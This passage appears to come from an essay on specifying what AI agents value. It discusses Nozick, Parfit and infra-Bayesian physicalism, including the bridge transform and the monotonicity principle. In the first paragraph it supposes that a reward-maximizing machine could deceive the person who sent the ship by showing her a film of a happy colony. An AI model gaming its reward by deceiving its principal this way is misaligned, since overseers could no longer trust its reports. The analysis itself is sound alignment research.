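Philosophers have long argued about whether people have reason to care about things that don't affect their experience. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank, believing it was all real. He thought we would refuse to plug in for life because we want to do certain things, not just feel as if we were doing them. Such a machine could show the person who sent the ship a film of a happy colony every day. This would maximize a reward function over observations, but a sender who cared about the passengers would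 still want them to have the supplies.

A common objection is that people refuse Nozick's machine because they prefer the life they are used to, whether or not it is real. When the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they had been in such a machine all along, many of them chose to stay. The objection weakens Nozick's evidence about what people value for themselves. It is weaker when applied to the ship, because the supplies make no difference to the sender's own life, so familiarity can't explain why she would pay for them.

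In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines meeting a stranger on a train. He comes to share her hopes and strongly wants her to succeed, but they never meet again. Parfit found it implausible that her success would make his own life better if he never learned of it, and concluded that fulfilling a desire doesn't always benefit the person who has it. Defenders of the view he attacked can reply that his desire has probably faded by the time she succeeds, and that only desires a person still has should count. This reply doesn't help with a sender who thinks about the passengers every day until she dies.

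Parfit asks what is good for the person who has the desire, whereas a reward function specifies what an agent should bring about. A designer can therefore agree with Parfit that the colony's survival would do the sender no good and still want a machine that buys the supplies.

### A loss function over computations

Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed *infra-Bayesian physicalism* in 2021. It replaces the reward with a *loss*, which the agent tries to keep small. The loss depends on which computations the universe runs rather than on the agent's actions and observations. Kosoy explained the theory to Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, an episode of a podcast about AI safety research.

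She was motivated partly by a fault in agents like AIXI, whose hypotheses predict the agent's own observations. Suppose someone throws a towel over such an agent's camera and every pixel goes black. The agent has to take seriously the hypothesis that the laws of physics change whenever all the pixels are black. That condition is very short in a program that produces camera images, so the hypothesis is only slightly more complex than the true one. In a description of the whole universe, the same condition would be long and contrived, because it would have to pick out one camera among all other objects. A rule that deletes ships at one observer's horizon is contrived in the same way, because it has to pick out that observer.

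A hypothesis in the new theory therefore describes the universe from outside. It consists of a set of possible histories of the physical world, which can be described in any terms, such as tennis balls, atoms or quantum fields, and a set of tables, each of which lists an output for every program the agent might consider. The hypothesis connects the two. For example, if a computer on a desk is running a program, then histories in which its screen shows 1 are paired with tables in which the program's output is 1. "Infra-Bayesian" means that the hypothesis can contain many probability distributions where the agent has no basis for choosing one, and the agent then judges each policy by the worst of them.

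The next step is to work out which programs the universe runs, and this is the job of the *bridge transform*. It compares what the physical world would look like if a program had one output with what it would look like if the program had another. If the two pictures never overlap, the universe is certainly running the program. If they are identical, the agent has no reason to think so. In between, the amount of overlap sets a probability. Suppose a lamp would be green with probability 0.9 if a program's output were 1, but with probability 0.2 if it were 0, and is otherwise red. The distance between the two distributions is

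$$d = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P_1(x) - P_0(x)| = \frac{1}{2}\left(|0.9-0.2| + |0.1-0.8|\right) = 0.7,$$

so the universe is running the program with a probability of at least 0.7.

An agent uses the same test to locate itself in the world. It knows its own program, which takes a history of actions and observations as input and produces the next action. To check whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the agent asks whether the world would look different if its program, given the sight of a red room, raised the left hand instead of the right. If so, the universe runs the program on that input under that hypothesis, and the agent should expect to see the room.

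The loss function has the form $L(y, \alpha)$, where $y$ is the true table of outputs and $\alpha$ is the set of tables that the physical history leaves open. If every table in $\alpha$ gives 63 as the result of $7 \times 9$, the universe has computed that product somewhere, perhaps in a calculator or in someone's head. On this view a person's thoughts and feelings are also a computation. If a passenger's mind responded differently to a sunrise, she would say or do something different, and the planet around her would change slightly. The universe is therefore running her program, and the loss function can count it however far she is from the agent.

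To decide about the supplies, the agent compares what happens if its own program outputs "buy" with what happens if it outputs "build the clinic". If the supplies raise the chance that the universe keeps running the passengers' programs from 0.5 to 0.9, and the loss function values the colony and the clinic as before, the agent again finds a benefit of 9 for the supplies and 7 for the clinic. The agent doesn't need a map from new states to old ones when it adopts better physics, because the bridge transform converts every physical description into statements about programs. The loss function also takes the same inputs whatever sensors an agent has, so a designer could in principle give a machine the same loss function as a person.

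The designer still has to say which programs count as a passenger living well. For a machine whose goal is paperclips, Kosoy suggests choosing a model of physics in which paperclips are well defined, and valuing the computations that make up that model. She thinks a similar account could use programs that represent people, or society as a whole. The problem of specifying human values then becomes one of choosing the right programs, which is itself hard.

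The theory also commits the agent to valuing a perfect simulation as much as the real thing. If a computer at home simulated the colony in full detail, a physicalist agent would be just as satisfied as if the ship had arrived. A film of the colony would not satisfy it, because a film shows people without running the computations that make up their minds. The same might be true of Nozick's machine, which might need no more computing to produce a face than a cartoon does.

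The number of copies makes no difference either. Kosoy asks Filan to imagine one AI on two servers in separate rooms, then on two servers side by side, then on a single machine that computes every byte twice to guard against errors. Since nobody can say where two copies become one, she concludes that a program either runs on a given input or doesn't. On this view, if two ships carried exact duplicates who would lead identical lives, supplies for the second ship would be worth nothing once the first was safe. Many people would disagree, although real passengers would soon have different experiences and so count separately.

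### Why more computation could never be worse

In the original version of the theory, an agent's wish that some program not run cannot affect its choices. Kosoy calls this the theory's weirdest and most controversial feature. The agent can be certain that the universe runs a program, but never certain that it does not, because a finer description of the physical world could always reveal more programs running. For all the agent knows, something smaller than quantum fields encodes large numbers of suffering people. The agent plans for the worst case, which is always that the unwanted program runs, whatever the agent does.

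Kosoy and Appel therefore require the loss to stay the same or fall when the universe runs more programs, a condition called the *monotonicity principle*. Kosoy illustrates it with a selfish agent that has no memory and cares about only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. The universe may run the agent's program on the sight of red, on the sight of green, on both or on neither. Under the principle, "neither" must be the worst outcome and "both" the best, with red alone and green alone in between.

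Suppose the red room is pleasant and the green room is agony, so the designer wants the losses in the middle column of this table.

| The agent experiences | Loss the designer wants | Loss that governs the agent's choices |
|---|---|---|
| neither room | 5 | 10 |
| the red room only | 0 | 5 |
| the green room only | 10 | 10 |
| both rooms | 5 | 5 |

Her figures break the rule, because the green room is worse than nothing. If she uses them anyway, the worst-case reasoning replaces each loss with the highest loss found in that case or in any case where more programs run, as the last column shows. The agent is then indifferent between agony and never existing, and if it is going to see the red room, it doesn't mind also seeing the green one.

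For an agent that cares about other people, the principle implies that the destruction of everything is the worst possible outcome, and that creating a separate world can never make things worse. A colony beyond the horizon soon becomes a separate world. If the passengers would spend their lives in misery on a barren planet, a monotonic agent could not prefer to keep the ship at home for their sake. It also could not give the torture box a negative value.

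Kosoy accepts that people seem to have preferences of this kind, and has listed several possible explanations. The framework may be wrong or incomplete, or human beings may not be physicalist agents. People may also be confused when they consider some lives worse than death. Another possibility is that a miserable life is bad because it takes the place of a happy one, since a finite universe has room for only so many computations. This would explain why an agent should choose a happy colony over a miserable one, but not why it should choose bare rock that nobody would ever use over a miserable colony.

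Kosoy and Appel thought that the principle might do little harm in practice, since an AI usually has no incentive to create separate worlds. But they noted that an AI that had to find a compromise between several people might give each person a separate world, and overlook that Alice's contained things Bob would regard as atrocities. Sending each person away on a ship would be one way to separate them like this.

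### A version without the restriction

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025) presents a version of the theory without the principle, and credits Kosoy with the mathematics. It changes the bridge transform, which originally allowed for every program that might be running. The new, *conservative* transform starts from the cases in which the universe runs as little as the physical description permits, so a program counts as running only if something in the hypothesis requires it. An agent can then believe that a program is not running, and a preference against that program can affect what the agent does. The designer can therefore use the middle column of the table unchanged, and a sender can prefer an empty planet to a miserable colony.

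In the new version, a hypothesis still cannot be confident of a program's result unless the universe runs that program. This gives an agent a reason to be careful about its own thinking. To know exactly how a passenger would suffer without supplies, it would have to compute her suffering in full, which would bring about what it wanted to prevent. It can still predict that she would suffer, just as we can predict that a stranger would dislike a broken leg.

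Under the conservative transform, an agent that narrows down its beliefs can add possibilities, when it should only rule them out. Ogren gives a counterexample with a single program, two possible outputs and a physical world with only one possible history. An agent that knows nothing about how the program relates to the world concludes that the universe is not running it. If the agent then becomes certain that the output is 1, it concludes that the universe is running the program. The original transform avoids this because a completely ignorant agent treats every combination as possible.

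A larger gap is that neither version yet has a theory of learning, so an agent could value the passengers with no guarantee that it will learn how to serve them well. Ogren calls the missing theory the biggest remaining hole, and names regret bounds for physicalist agents as the most important research direction. In the interview with Filan, Kosoy sketched the kind of result she expected. If an agent can find out which universe it is in by an experiment that loses it nothing, it should do as well as if it had known from the start. Such a result would not cover the colony's fate, because no experiment reveals it. Kosoy also believes that part of the old restriction will survive in any theory of learning, since an agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that it is not.

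Some readers find the formalism hard to connect to their existing beliefs. One researcher told Kosoy that it gave consistent answers to his questions but was still only a "plausible guess". He could not derive it from his intuitions about when a physical process carries out a computation, and saw no reason to accept that the universe contains a table of outputs as well as physical states. The bridge transform is open to this complaint because it involves considering how the world would look if $7 \times 9$ had a different result, which is impossible. Kosoy replied that explanations of intuitions depend on messy details of human psychology. She prefers to ask whether a claim supports an elegant mathematical theory that meets reasonable requirements and fits with other well-supported theories. Even by that standard, the theory is unfinished until someone proves a regret bound for it.
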